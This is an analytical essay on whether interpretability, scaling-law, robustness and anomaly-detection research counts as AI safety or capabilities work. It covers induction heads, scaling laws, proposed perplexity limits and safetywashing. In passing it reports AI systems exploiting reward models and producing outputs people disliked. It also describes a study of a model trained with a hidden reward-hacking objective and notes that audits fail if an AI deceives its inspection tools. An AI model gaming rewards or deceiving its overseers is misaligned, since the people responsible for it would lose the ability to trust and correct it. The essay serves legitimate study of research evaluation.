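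The field has changed its mind somewhat, but less than the new label suggests. Hubinger recommended *Zoom In* to safety researchers when it appeared, and OpenAI had already called the atlas safety-relevant. In 2018, DeepMind's safety blog had included monitoring AI systems in its definition of AI safety. Several informed readers in 2020 called the circuits work safety research.

Much of the contrast arises because Riedel and Deibel classified papers by why people wrote them, while the recent counts sort papers by topic, regardless of motive. "Thread: Circuits" would have counted as safety research in 2020 if sorted by topic, and many interpretability papers from 2026 might not count if sorted by motive. The label is also attached to the introductory page for the whole series, not to *Zoom In* or *Curve Detectors*, and it most likely reflects a close call by two careful people applying a strict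 rule. It is therefore weak evidence of what people in 2020 thought of interpretability.

### Whether understanding networks speeds up capabilities

Interpretability does well on the generality test because visualizing a neuron doesn't make the network more capable. But the test can miss an indirect effect, because a researcher may use the visualization to design a better network. Hubinger's post has a section on whether Olah's work speeds up capabilities, and the answer begins "Yes, it probably does".

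Olah was willing to accept that. He thought it depended on whether people who understand networks could design better ones than automated search could. If they could, AI would advance faster, but researchers would also shift to building systems they understood, which he expected to help safety more. If they couldn't, interpretability would lose one of its benefits but do little to speed up AI, and auditing would still be useful. In 2019 he thought deliberate design was so far behind automated search that he expected a good deal of safety benefit before it had any serious effect on capabilities. The best example of such an effect he could think of was a 2016 article explaining why image-generating networks often produce checkerboard patterns and how to prevent them. He said even that article was less about benchmark scores than about getting models to do what people intend.

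Two replies to the post raised good objections. One reader pointed out that most researchers combine a little theory with a lot of trial and error. With a better theory, they can skip some experiments and find a more powerful system sooner, but nobody understands the new system either. Another worried that partial understanding could be worse than none if it made AI capable but wasn't enough to make it safe. The safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that in almost every branch of engineering, people build things that do what they want by understanding how the parts work. He thought the direct effect of understanding was good, and that anyone who feared an indirect harm needed a more complicated story about where the field stands. I find Shah's presumption reasonable for bridges but less so for AI, because large networks became very capable while hardly anyone understood them.

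Circuits researchers had by then turned from image classifiers to transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. In 2022, a team at Anthropic described "induction heads", parts of a transformer that find an earlier appearance of the current word and predict that whatever followed it then will follow it again. Capabilities researchers read this work too, and by 2023 people who worried about publishing interpretability research had more concrete examples to point to, often the network designs H3 and Hyena.

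The papers partly support them. Transformers compare every word in a text with every other, which takes a lot of computing for long texts. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues investigated why a type of network that needs less computing was worse at language. They gave it two small artificial tests of memory, one of which came from the work on induction heads. It did badly, so they designed H3 to pass the tests, and H3 came close to a transformer at predicting ordinary text. In *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023), Poli, Massaroli and colleagues added harder versions of these tests. On texts of moderate length, their design matched a transformer with about 20% less computing for training.

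In both cases, interpretability gave researchers a way to diagnose a weakness, but not the design that fixed it. The other memory test was older and did not come from circuits research, so the researchers could probably have found the weakness without induction heads. But H3 influenced a later design called Mamba, and some companies have used Mamba layers alongside transformer layers in their models. Interpretability therefore contributed to capabilities, but probably only a little. That contribution came from research on language models in 2022, and only indirectly from the image papers of 2017–2020.

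Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan discussed what to do about such cases in "Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?" (2023). They thought the answer depends on how much a particular finding helps alignment and how easily others could use it to advance capabilities. They recommended publishing low-risk work widely and showing riskier work to a few trusted people first. This is sensible, but researchers who follow it have to guess who will find a use for their results. For example, the discovery of induction heads helped explain how transformers work, and it would have been hard to foresee their use as a test for competing architectures.

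### What the 2020 approach has achieved

Auditing, the benefit Olah ranked highest, has since had a serious trial. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit the flaws of reward models, then asked four teams who did not know this to work out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded. The exercise resembled the game Olah's team had played in 2019, but with a harder target. Interpretability tools worked, but so did eliciting revealing behaviour from the model and searching its training data. The trial therefore shows that such audits can succeed, but not that they need interpretability.

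Those tools also no longer focused on the individual neurons that Cammarata and colleagues studied. Because of superposition, many researchers instead trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to re-describe a layer's activity as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Gorton (2024) tried this on the early layers of InceptionV1, finding more curve detectors that filled gaps in the known family and splitting some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts. These results support the claim that networks contain understandable features, but weaken the case for looking for them in single neurons.

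In late 2026, opinion began to shift back. "Neural Networks Are Already Clean" (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that individual neurons are mostly understandable after all, estimating that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job if positive and negative activations count separately. Cammarata co-wrote the 2020 papers and now works for an interpretability company, so he has some stake in this conclusion. But "Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1" (Anthropic, November 2026) separately found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

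If they are right, the scientific bet of 2020 was better than it looked a few years later. Auditors could read a network directly, without first training another network that might miss something. That would make audits simpler, but not necessarily reliable. Hubinger wrote in 2019 that Olah's case for auditing holds as long as the AI is not actively trying to deceive the tools, a condition that the work on curve detectors never tested.

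## Scaling studies: a forecasting tool or a recipe for larger models

Scaling studies, like interpretability research, measure networks without changing them. They measure how a network's errors shrink as it gets more data, parameters or computing power. A government can use the results to prepare for more capable AI, and a company can use them to decide how large a model to build.

### Data and computing power

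The first broad study came from Baidu, the Chinese search company. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained versions of leading networks for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition on larger and larger portions of a dataset. At each step they roughly doubled the portion and looked for the network size that produced the fewest errors on new examples. Running all the experiments on a single graphics processor would have taken about 50 years.

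Once a network had enough data to do better than guessing, its error followed a power law in all four fields:

error = α · m^β

Here m is the number of training examples, α is a constant, and β is a negative number that sets how steeply the error falls. For language models that predict whole words, β was about −0.066, so doubling the data multiplied the error by 2^−0.066, a cut of about 4.5%. For image recognition, β was about −0.31, and doubling the data cut the error by 19%. Most earlier theory had predicted a β of −0.5 or −1, which would have meant cuts of 29% or 50%.

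Better network designs lowered the whole error curve but did not make it steeper. Hestness and colleagues concluded that a company could rely on data and computing power for steady gains, whereas new designs "depend on unreliable epiphany". They wrote about better products and faster chips and did not discuss safety.

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) measured the computing power used in the largest training runs in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or about 10^20 operations. According to AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, OpenAI tried to estimate the operations each run actually performed, rather than the hardware's peak capacity.

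OpenAI's "AI and Compute" (2018) found that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012 and grown more than 300,000-fold. At the Moore's law rate of doubling every two years, it would have grown only about sevenfold. OpenAI said it published the analysis because, if the trend continued, it was "worth preparing for the implications of systems far outside today's capabilities."

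Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, also used the trend to argue that AGI might be near. But Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, pointed out that the data can easily support the opposite conclusion. If the progress since 2012 required 300,000 times more computing power, progress may slow when nobody can afford the next increase. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, had already considered what would happen if experiments kept growing so fast. A doubling time of 3.4 months means growing about 11.5-fold a year. Even if the price of computing halved every two years, spending would have to grow about eightfold a year, and a $10 million training run would become one of about $360 billion in five years. Researchers who later extended the data to mid-2021 found a slower doubling time of about six months.

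### The power law for model size

In January 2020, a team at OpenAI led by Sam McCandlish and the physicist Jared Kaplan measured how language models' errors varied with model size, data and computing power. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the team trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

The scaling studies measured a model's error by its loss. If a model gives a probability of 10% to the word that actually comes next, its loss on that word is −ln(0.10), or about 2.3. At 20%, the loss would be about 1.6. The model's overall loss is the average over a long text. Some researchers prefer perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between ten equally likely words.

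For models with plenty of data and training time, Kaplan and colleagues found

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (leaving out those that only encode the vocabulary and the position of words), and N_c is a constant of about 8.8 × 10^13. Ten times as many parameters multiply the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, which is a cut of about 16%.

| Parameters | Loss from the formula | Perplexity |
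|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 2.74 | 16 |
| 1.5 billion | 2.30 | 10 |
| 15 billion | 1.93 | 7 |
| 150 billion | 1.62 | 5 |

The last two rows go beyond the models in the study. Each tenfold increase in parameters cuts the loss by the same percentage, but the absolute gains get smaller. Halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters. Kaplan and colleagues also found that changing the ratio of the network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 had little effect on the loss.

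"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" reported similar laws for data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for computing power, with an exponent of 0.050. Nobody had a good theory of why any of these laws held. They had to fail eventually, because no model can predict text perfectly, and their predictions contradicted each other at around a trillion parameters.

### How to divide a computing budget

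A company with a fixed amount of computing power can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more text. Kaplan and colleagues worked out which split gives the lowest loss. If C is the computing power, N the model's size and D the amount of text, their answer was

N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) implied that a company with ten times the computing power should make its model about 5.4 times larger, use only about 1.9 times as much text, and stop training well before the model stops improving. The paper estimated that this approach reached the same loss with 65% less computing power than the usual practice of training a smaller model until it had nearly finished improving.

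The advice about size turned out to be wrong. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) describes how Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind refined the strategy in 2022. They found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the computing power should go into a model about 3.2 times larger, trained on about 3.2 times as much text. Their model of 70 billion parameters outperformed DeepMind's earlier model of 280 billion, although each took about as much computing power to train. Loss still fell predictably under the new rule, but companies had been building models too large for the amount of text they used.

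### What the authors wanted

The 2020 paper gives no safety motive, so a count of safety papers based on stated motives would leave it out. Its introduction presents language as a good subject for studying AI, and its conclusion recommends more research on training very large models. The acknowledgements thank Christiano, Olah and Ajeya Cotra for discussions and comments on drafts. This shows that people worried about advanced AI were interested in the work, but not that this worry motivated it.

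The safety case came later, in Anthropic's 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety*. Four of the paper's authors, Kaplan, McCandlish, Amodei and Tom Brown, had co-founded the company. Anthropic argued that some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability and that some safety methods work only on large models, so safety researchers would need access to the most capable models. It also recalled that scaling laws had helped to justify the expense of GPT-3, and that another motive had been to get models that could read and write, because such models would be easier to train to engage with human values.

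This agrees with Amodei's recollection that OpenAI scaled up its models for the sake of RLHF. But the same group of people gave both accounts years later, and Anthropic's business depends on the conclusion that safety-minded people should build large models. The motive may well have been sincere, but a reader in January 2020 could not have found it in the paper and had good reason to label the paper capabilities research.

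*AI and compute* does better on this test because it expressed concern about preparation when it was published. That concern was compatible with ambition, since Brockman was using the same graph to argue that AGI might arrive soon.

### From the formula to GPT-3

Four months after the scaling paper, OpenAI published GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the largest model in the study. All ten people who wrote the scaling paper also worked on GPT-3. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, attributes the development of large models such as GPT-3 to the scaling paper's rule for dividing computing power. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion fragments of text, fewer than two for each parameter, a split of the kind the rule favours. The link between the scaling paper and GPT-3 is therefore very direct, and other companies relied on the same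 kind of forecast for the larger training runs that followed.

The generality test fits a scaling law poorly because there is nothing in a model to switch on or off. The rule for dividing computing power is easier to test, since a company can choose whether to follow it. A 65% saving in computing power is a gain in general capability and would help a company with any language task. The saving was also the paper's main practical result, so it is hard to excuse as a side effect, the way Hendrycks and Mazeika excused their faster text generator.

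Some people also used the work for safety, though this use was small compared with the commercial one. Cotra's 2020 draft forecast of when transformative AI might arrive depended heavily on how much computing power training would require and how much people would pay for it. Funders and researchers used such forecasts to decide what to work on.

### Who else was close

Baidu's study is the best evidence that others would have found the scaling laws. It appeared two years before OpenAI's, had no connection to safety research, and already showed power laws for language models. Kaplan and colleagues called this line of work "perhaps the closest to ours". *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, published by Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues in September 2019, studied how error depends on model size and data together. Kaplan and colleagues noted that its formula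 resembled their own. With two other groups so close, somebody would very probably have published a similar law for language models within a year or so.

Baidu's work had some connection to the people who later worried about safety. Before moving to Google, Amodei worked at Baidu on a speech recogniser called Deep Speech 2, whose errors also fell as a power law with more data. One of his co-authors, Gregory Diamos, helped write the 2017 study. But this was product research at a search company, and Baidu continued it without Amodei.

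It is less clear whether anyone else would have acted on the result. In the Baidu study by Hestness and colleagues, the size of the best word-prediction model grew roughly as D^0.69, where D is the amount of training data, so a model ten times larger went with about 28 times as much text. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model ten times larger needed only about 5.5 times as much text to avoid memorising its examples. The two studies used different kinds of network, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggested very different data requirements for a huge model. Because error fell slowly as data grew, Hestness and colleagues thought language models would need significantly more data to improve much. A manager who read that in 2017 could reasonably have decided against funding a much larger model.

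For two years, nobody used Baidu's result to justify anything like GPT-3. This looks more like one of Sandberg's sleeping beauties than like a race between inventors. By Hao's account, Google's leaders held back even after GPT-3. Willingness to bet a great deal of money on the curve seems to have been scarce, even though the curve itself was known. If so, the safety-minded researchers at OpenAI probably sped up AI by making that bet, and the measurement alone did much less.

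Publishing the paper probably mattered even less. OpenAI already had the results and could have trained GPT-3 without publishing them. Its competitors would then have learned from GPT-3 four months later that a much larger model worked much better. The paper saved them some experiments, but its advice on how much text to use was wrong.

### Preparing for AI and paying for it

The argument for publishing scaling studies is that people prepare better for changes they can see coming. If model performance improved in random jumps, regulators and safety researchers would always be reacting to the latest jump. With a reliable scaling curve, they can estimate how good the next few years' models will be at prediction and begin work before those models exist.

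The curve predicts a model's loss, not the abilities a regulator cares about. The formula gives a loss of about 1.6 for a model with 150 billion parameters, but that number does not show whether the model can write working software or help someone attack a power station. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvements in loss might hide "seemingly qualitative changes in capability", much as figures for economic growth do not show which technologies people will invent.

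The argument against calling scaling studies safety research is that the curves used for forecasting also make large models a less risky investment. Before 2020, a company that spent millions of dollars on one training run might have ended up with a model hardly better than the last. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) reported smooth trends, some of them over more than seven orders of magnitude, and no sign that they were about to stop.

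I think the argument against calling the 2020 paper a tool for preparation is stronger. An investor needs only some confidence that the next model will be better, but a regulator needs to know what it will be better at, which the paper could not predict. *AI and compute* has a better claim to be a tool for preparation, because it warned that training runs were growing quickly without explaining how to make them more efficient. However, it may also have encouraged competitors to spend more.

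### Loss as a limit on AI

In late 2026, perplexity, a measure that had helped to justify larger models, became part of a proposal to restrain them. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that AI companies should use it as a shared measure of progress. He published the perplexity of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code that it had kept out of their training. He proposed that developers commit to common limits and not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI systems had improved by an agreed amount. He acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify publishing them.

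A week later, Altman and Brockman, by then OpenAI's chief executive and president, made a broader version of the proposal. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want companies to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

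The published figures were informative even without a limit. By 2026 Cotra had moved to METR, which evaluates AI systems. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since then. This means perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second. Under the 2020 law, steady growth in computing power should produce gradually smaller improvements, so it would not explain this acceleration.

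The jump may simply be OpenAI catching up, in which case it should not last. On LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, pointed out that the company had reportedly failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, and that Brockman had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. A few months of data from one company cannot rule out a lasting acceleration, but anyone who sets a limit by extending the new line should be cautious.

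Kaplan himself has doubts about using loss as a limit. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's loss figures in reply to Pachocki's, and called loss "an excellent research tool" for forecasting how strong a model will be after its first stage of training. But loss reflects only that stage, and the reinforcement learning that follows can add a great deal to a model's capability. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of general capability. Companies under a limit on loss would have a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. They could also use the waiting time to find better ways to train the next model.

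In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress would continue if perplexity were capped. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability scores at a fixed perplexity rose about 52% as fast as the scores of the best such models overall. If the same held for the leading companies' models, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result transfers so directly, since companies that could no longer lower perplexity would put more effort into improving their models in other ways.

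Two further problems were already visible in the 2020 paper. The constants in its formulas depend on how a developer splits text into fragments, so two companies' figures are hard to compare unless both use the same method. Nobody knows the lowest loss any model could reach, either. If that floor were 1.5, a fall from 1.7 to 1.6 would look small but would remove half of the avoidable loss. A limit that seemed cautious could therefore allow a large change in ability.

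Companies might also cheat on a perplexity limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that developers could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, because that text contains Z, and so might pass as much weaker than it was. They still think a limit would be good, though not as good as other ways of slowing AI down, and would accept it as part of a larger set of rules.

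Because of the scaling studies, a limit on loss has one practical advantage over tests of dangerous abilities, which need a model that is at least partly trained. Before building a large model, a company can train a few much smaller ones and use a scaling law to estimate whether the large model's loss would cross the limit.

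## Robustness and anomaly detection: labelling by measurement

A robust network keeps working when its inputs are unusual or designed to fool it. Robustness researchers usually report two scores for a new method, one for how well the network handles such inputs and one for how well it does its ordinary job. These scores might make it possible to measure whether a paper advanced safety or capabilities, whereas the disputes over reward learning and scaling ended in guesses about motives and about what would have happened otherwise.

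### Small changes that fool a network

Suppose a network correctly labels a photograph as a dog. Somebody then changes the colour of every pixel by an amount too small to notice, and the network labels the picture as a frog. An adversarial example is an input designed to cause a mistake.

The changes can be tiny because there are so many of them. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Suppose, to simplify, that a network multiplies each number by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results, and that any total above zero means "dog". The photograph scores 0.5. An attacker then moves every number by 8 steps on its scale of 255, always in the direction that lowers the total. The total falls by

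3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96,

which takes it to −0.46, and the network no longer sees a dog. Real networks are more complicated than this, but over such short distances they often behave in a similar way.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used an attack that alters an image in many small steps. At each step, the software calculates how every pixel affects the network's loss and changes each one slightly in the direction that increases the loss. It then pulls back any pixel that has moved too far from its original value. Olah and his colleagues used much the same method to make their pictures of what neurons detect.

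The defence is to train the network on these attacks. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where x is an image, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters, L the loss, and δ any change within the permitted limit. The inner part finds the most damaging change to each image, and the outer part adjusts the network to do well even then.

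Mądry and colleagues tested adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. With ordinary training, their network labelled 95.2% of new photographs correctly. With adversarial training, it labelled 87.3% of untouched photographs correctly, and 45.8% when the attacker could move each colour value by up to 8 steps. They called this level of robustness "still far from satisfactory". Reaching it also took a large network. Some small networks trained against strong attacks learned only to give the same answer for every image.

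The stated motive was security. The paper mentions self-driving cars, face recognition and the detection of malicious software, but not advanced AI.

### Noticing unfamiliar inputs

A network trained to sort photographs into ten classes will put an X-ray into one of the ten, because those are its only possible outputs. An anomaly detector is supposed to flag that the X-ray doesn't belong in any of them, so that the system can ask a person or act cautiously.

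The simplest detector treats an input as probably unfamiliar if the network's highest probability for any class is low. But networks are often very confident on unfamiliar inputs too. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, fixed much of this by also training the network to assign low confidence to a large collection of unrelated images.

They did so by adding a second penalty to the usual one. For each unrelated image, this second penalty is the average of −ln(p) over the ten classes, where p is the probability the network gives each class. A network that gives one class 91% and the other nine 1% each receives a penalty of about 4.15. If it gives every class 10%, the penalty is 2.30, the lowest possible. For images, the second penalty counted half as much as the first.

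Researchers often score detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen anomaly a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen ordinary input. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector scores 100%. On CIFAR-10, outlier exposure raised the AUROC from 89.3% to 97.8%. With the detector set to catch 95% of anomalies, the share of ordinary images wrongly flagged fell from 34.9% to 9.5%.

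The result is more impressive because the anomalies in the tests came from different collections than the ones in training. For example, a network that read house numbers was trained with photographs of natural scenes and objects as anomalies, and could then flag emojis as unfamiliar. Hendrycks and colleagues also weighted the second penalty so that it had a negligible effect on the network's accuracy on ordinary images. They motivated the work with the needs of systems already in use, such as detecting unknown diseases or failed sensors.

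### Safety research from some laboratories

Anomaly detection fits easily under distributional shift, the fifth problem in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", since a cleaning robot that notices it is somewhere new can stop and ask. Adversarial examples are a more extreme version of the same problem, since someone deliberately chooses an input that training did not prepare the network for. CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* counts defences against adversarial examples as part of robustness, one of its three areas.

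Riedel and Deibel's 2020 database mostly left such papers out, because inclusion required a motive connected with transformative AI. This rule was hard to apply evenly. A reader commenting on the database's announcement observed that it listed DeepMind's work on adversarial robustness fairly completely but ignored the same kind of work elsewhere. Following a suggestion, Riedel and Deibel also added papers by Hendrycks and two other robustness researchers, but guessed that a later review would drop them as "too near-term-motivated".

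Looking harder at DeepMind than at university departments made sense in a database for donors, but it meant two papers with the same method and introduction could get different labels depending on where their authors worked.

### Attackers who play by the rules

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) doubted that most of these defences made anything more secure. This criticism came from inside the field, since one co-author, Ian Goodfellow, had written one of the first papers on adversarial examples.

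Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty recent papers used much the same rules. The attacker receives a random image, may change it only slightly, and wins if the network mislabels it. They called these "toy games that do not relate to any specific security concern". Real attackers have more freedom. Somebody who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will put up with it, and a spammer can design an image from scratch.

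A favourite example in these papers was a stop sign subtly altered to make a self-driving car misread it. But it would be much easier to put a bag over the sign or knock it down, and a safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway. Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling case in which an attacker needed the change to be undetectable. It was also not obvious to them why anyone should want a classifier that resists tiny changes but misreads unaltered stop signs more often. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist such changes lost about eight percentage points of accuracy on unaltered images.

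The mathematical limit on changes was also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is almost invisible, but it changes most of the pixel values a lot. Many defences didn't work even under the field's own rules, and by 2018 other researchers had shown that 18 of them were weaker than reported.

This is a strong objection to the security motive, but Gilmer and colleagues aimed it only at papers that gave that motive. They accepted that there might be other good reasons to study small changes. In a forum post on research priorities, Hendrycks and a co-author gave one that doesn't require a human attacker. A future AI system may be trying to get a high score from another network that represents what people value. If that network has weaknesses, the system may find and exploit them, as an attacker does with an image classifier.

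Something like this had already happened on a small scale when OpenAI's summarisation models learned to write summaries that a reward model scored highly but people disliked. This risk is a good reason to call work on adversarial examples safety research. But Mądry and colleagues didn't give that reason, so a person who sorts papers by stated motives would miss it.

### Counting only gains above the trend

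Hendrycks and Mazeika's generality test requires only a safety score and a capability score, so we can use it to label a method without knowing the researchers' motives. Both scores are needed because many safety scores rise anyway as networks improve.

Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrated this in their 2022 guide with a graph of networks that classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The more accurate networks also tended to be better at detecting anomalies, so the points lay around a rising line. A method that only moves a network along this line makes it no safer than ordinary progress would have. To improve the balance between safety and capabilities, a method must lift the network above the line, so that it detects anomalies better than its accuracy would predict.

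If the line continued to 100% accuracy, AUROC would reach only about 88%. Given an ordinary photograph and an anomaly, a classifier that never mislabelled ordinary photographs would still rate the ordinary one as more anomalous about 12% of the time. Better classification alone would therefore not solve the problem, and researchers have to work on anomaly detection directly.

The slope of the line determines how much credit a method gets. Suppose AUROC rises by 0.3 points for every point of accuracy, so that the trend is

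AUROC = 88 − 0.3 × (100 − accuracy).

The slope is invented, but the end point matches the example. The trend predicts an AUROC of 79% for a network with 70% accuracy, and three research groups start from such a network. The first raises accuracy to 80% and AUROC to 82%, as the trend predicts, so it gets no credit for safety. The second leaves accuracy at 70% and raises AUROC to 85%, six points above the trend. The third reaches 80% accuracy and an AUROC of 86%. Only four of the seven points it gains in AUROC are above the trend, and a researcher who wanted to avoid any gain in capabilities would reject its method.

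By this standard, outlier exposure is safety research. It raised AUROC by 8.5 points on CIFAR-10 and hardly affected accuracy. Adversarial training also counts, since it makes the network more robust and less accurate.

Hendrycks has an interest in these verdicts, because he co-wrote both the guide and the paper on outlier exposure, and the guide uses anomaly detection as its running example of good safety research. The measurements are easy to check because he and his colleagues released their code, but the choice of what to measure is more a matter of judgement. Another of his papers shows how much that choice matters.

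### Pretraining, the hard case

In 2018, a group led by Kaiming He argued that pretraining on ImageNet was less useful than people thought. A pretrained network reached a given accuracy faster on its next task, but a network trained from scratch would catch up if it trained for long enough. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, replied that the benefit was in robustness and uncertainty estimates rather than accuracy.

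They trained a network on a shrunken version of ImageNet while attacking it, then briefly trained it on CIFAR-10, again under attack. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 photographs that each network labelled correctly.

| Training | Untouched photographs | Photographs under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial, after adversarial pretraining | 87.1% | 57.4% |

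Pretraining raised accuracy under attack by 11.6 points and changed ordinary accuracy by only 0.2. In separate experiments with ordinary pretraining, the networks also detected anomalies better, and their confidence estimates became more accurate. A researcher who followed Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice and considered only these results would call pretraining a safety method.

Safety would be an odd label for pretraining, the technique behind GPT-3 and every large language model since. The same paper contains evidence against it. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave the network many examples of some classes and few of others, as often happens in practice, pretraining cut its error rate on ordinary photographs from 23.7% to 8.0% in the most difficult version of the test, a large gain in plain accuracy. Whether pretraining looks like safety or capabilities research therefore depends on whether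 one tests it with balanced or unbalanced data.

Pretraining advances capabilities, but Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika did not invent it, and it was already widely used by 2019. They found that it also made networks more robust, and showed how to combine it with adversarial training. Capabilities researchers had plenty of reasons to pretrain without this paper, so it probably did more for safety than for capabilities. That judgment rests on a counterfactual, which benchmark scores can't measure.

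### Safetywashing

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested a large number of safety scores to see which rise with general progress. The title is their term for presenting capability gains as safety progress. Hendrycks was again a co-author.

For language models, they tabulated the results of 26 chatbots on twelve tests of general ability, including school mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. Each model had a row and each test had a column. They rescaled every column to the same average and spread, then used a standard technique called principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the columns that best separated the models. This sum, which they used as each model's capabilities score, accounted for about 71% of the variation in the table, so a model that did well on one test usually did well on the others.

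Next, they ranked the models by this score and again by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, the correlation (without ties) is

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)).

If two rankings of four models differ only in the order of the middle two, the sum of d² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 80%. Identical rankings give 100%, and reversed rankings give −100%. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. The ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

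About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. The table shows some of the results. A positive figure means that more capable models tended to be safer by that measure. For the image and confidence tests, plain accuracy replaced the capabilities score.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Labelling natural photographs that are hard for networks | 97.9% |
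| Brier score | Whether a language model's confidence matches its accuracy | 95.5% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Reasoning about sentences chosen because they fooled earlier models | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| RMS calibration error | Whether a language model's confidence matches its accuracy | 20.1% |
| GCG | Resisting automated attempts to get harmful answers | −28.4% |
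| Small changes to ImageNet photographs | Resisting the kind of attack used by Mądry and colleagues | −41.8% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |

Hendrycks helped create both ImageNet-A and ETHICS, so the method was at least not designed to favour his own benchmarks. Several results are also hard to guess from the names. ImageNet-A and attacks that make small changes to the input are both meant to test robustness, but only scores on ImageNet-A rise with accuracy.

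The Brier score and the RMS calibration error are supposed to measure the same thing, and a small example shows why they behave so differently. One model says it is 60% sure of every answer and gets 60% right. Another says 90% and gets 90% right. Both know exactly how reliable they are, so both have a calibration error of zero. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. The two models score

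0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 and 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09.

The second model gets a much better score only because it is more accurate. A company that reported its model's Brier score as a measure of safety could improve the score by training a larger model.

Ren and colleagues also criticised what they called "safety by association", the habit of treating whatever a safety team publishes as safety research. The uneven treatment of DeepMind's robustness papers in the 2020 database may be a mild case of this.

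### What a correlation says about a paper

A correlation across existing models partly reflects how companies happened to build them. Newer models are more capable, and their developers have usually done more to make them safe too. Capability and safety scores could therefore rise together even if greater capability didn't improve safety. If developers started removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, tests of that knowledge would also begin to look like tests of capability.

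The choice of models matters for the same reason. The figure of −41.8% for small changes comes from 63 adversarially trained networks. Ordinary networks can score zero under such attacks, however accurate they are, so including them could give a very different figure. The samples are also small, and many chatbots are closely related. Even with 26 independent models, a measured correlation of 40% would be compatible with a true one from about 0 to 70%. This uncertainty matters much less for results near 80% or 90% than for those near the cut-off.

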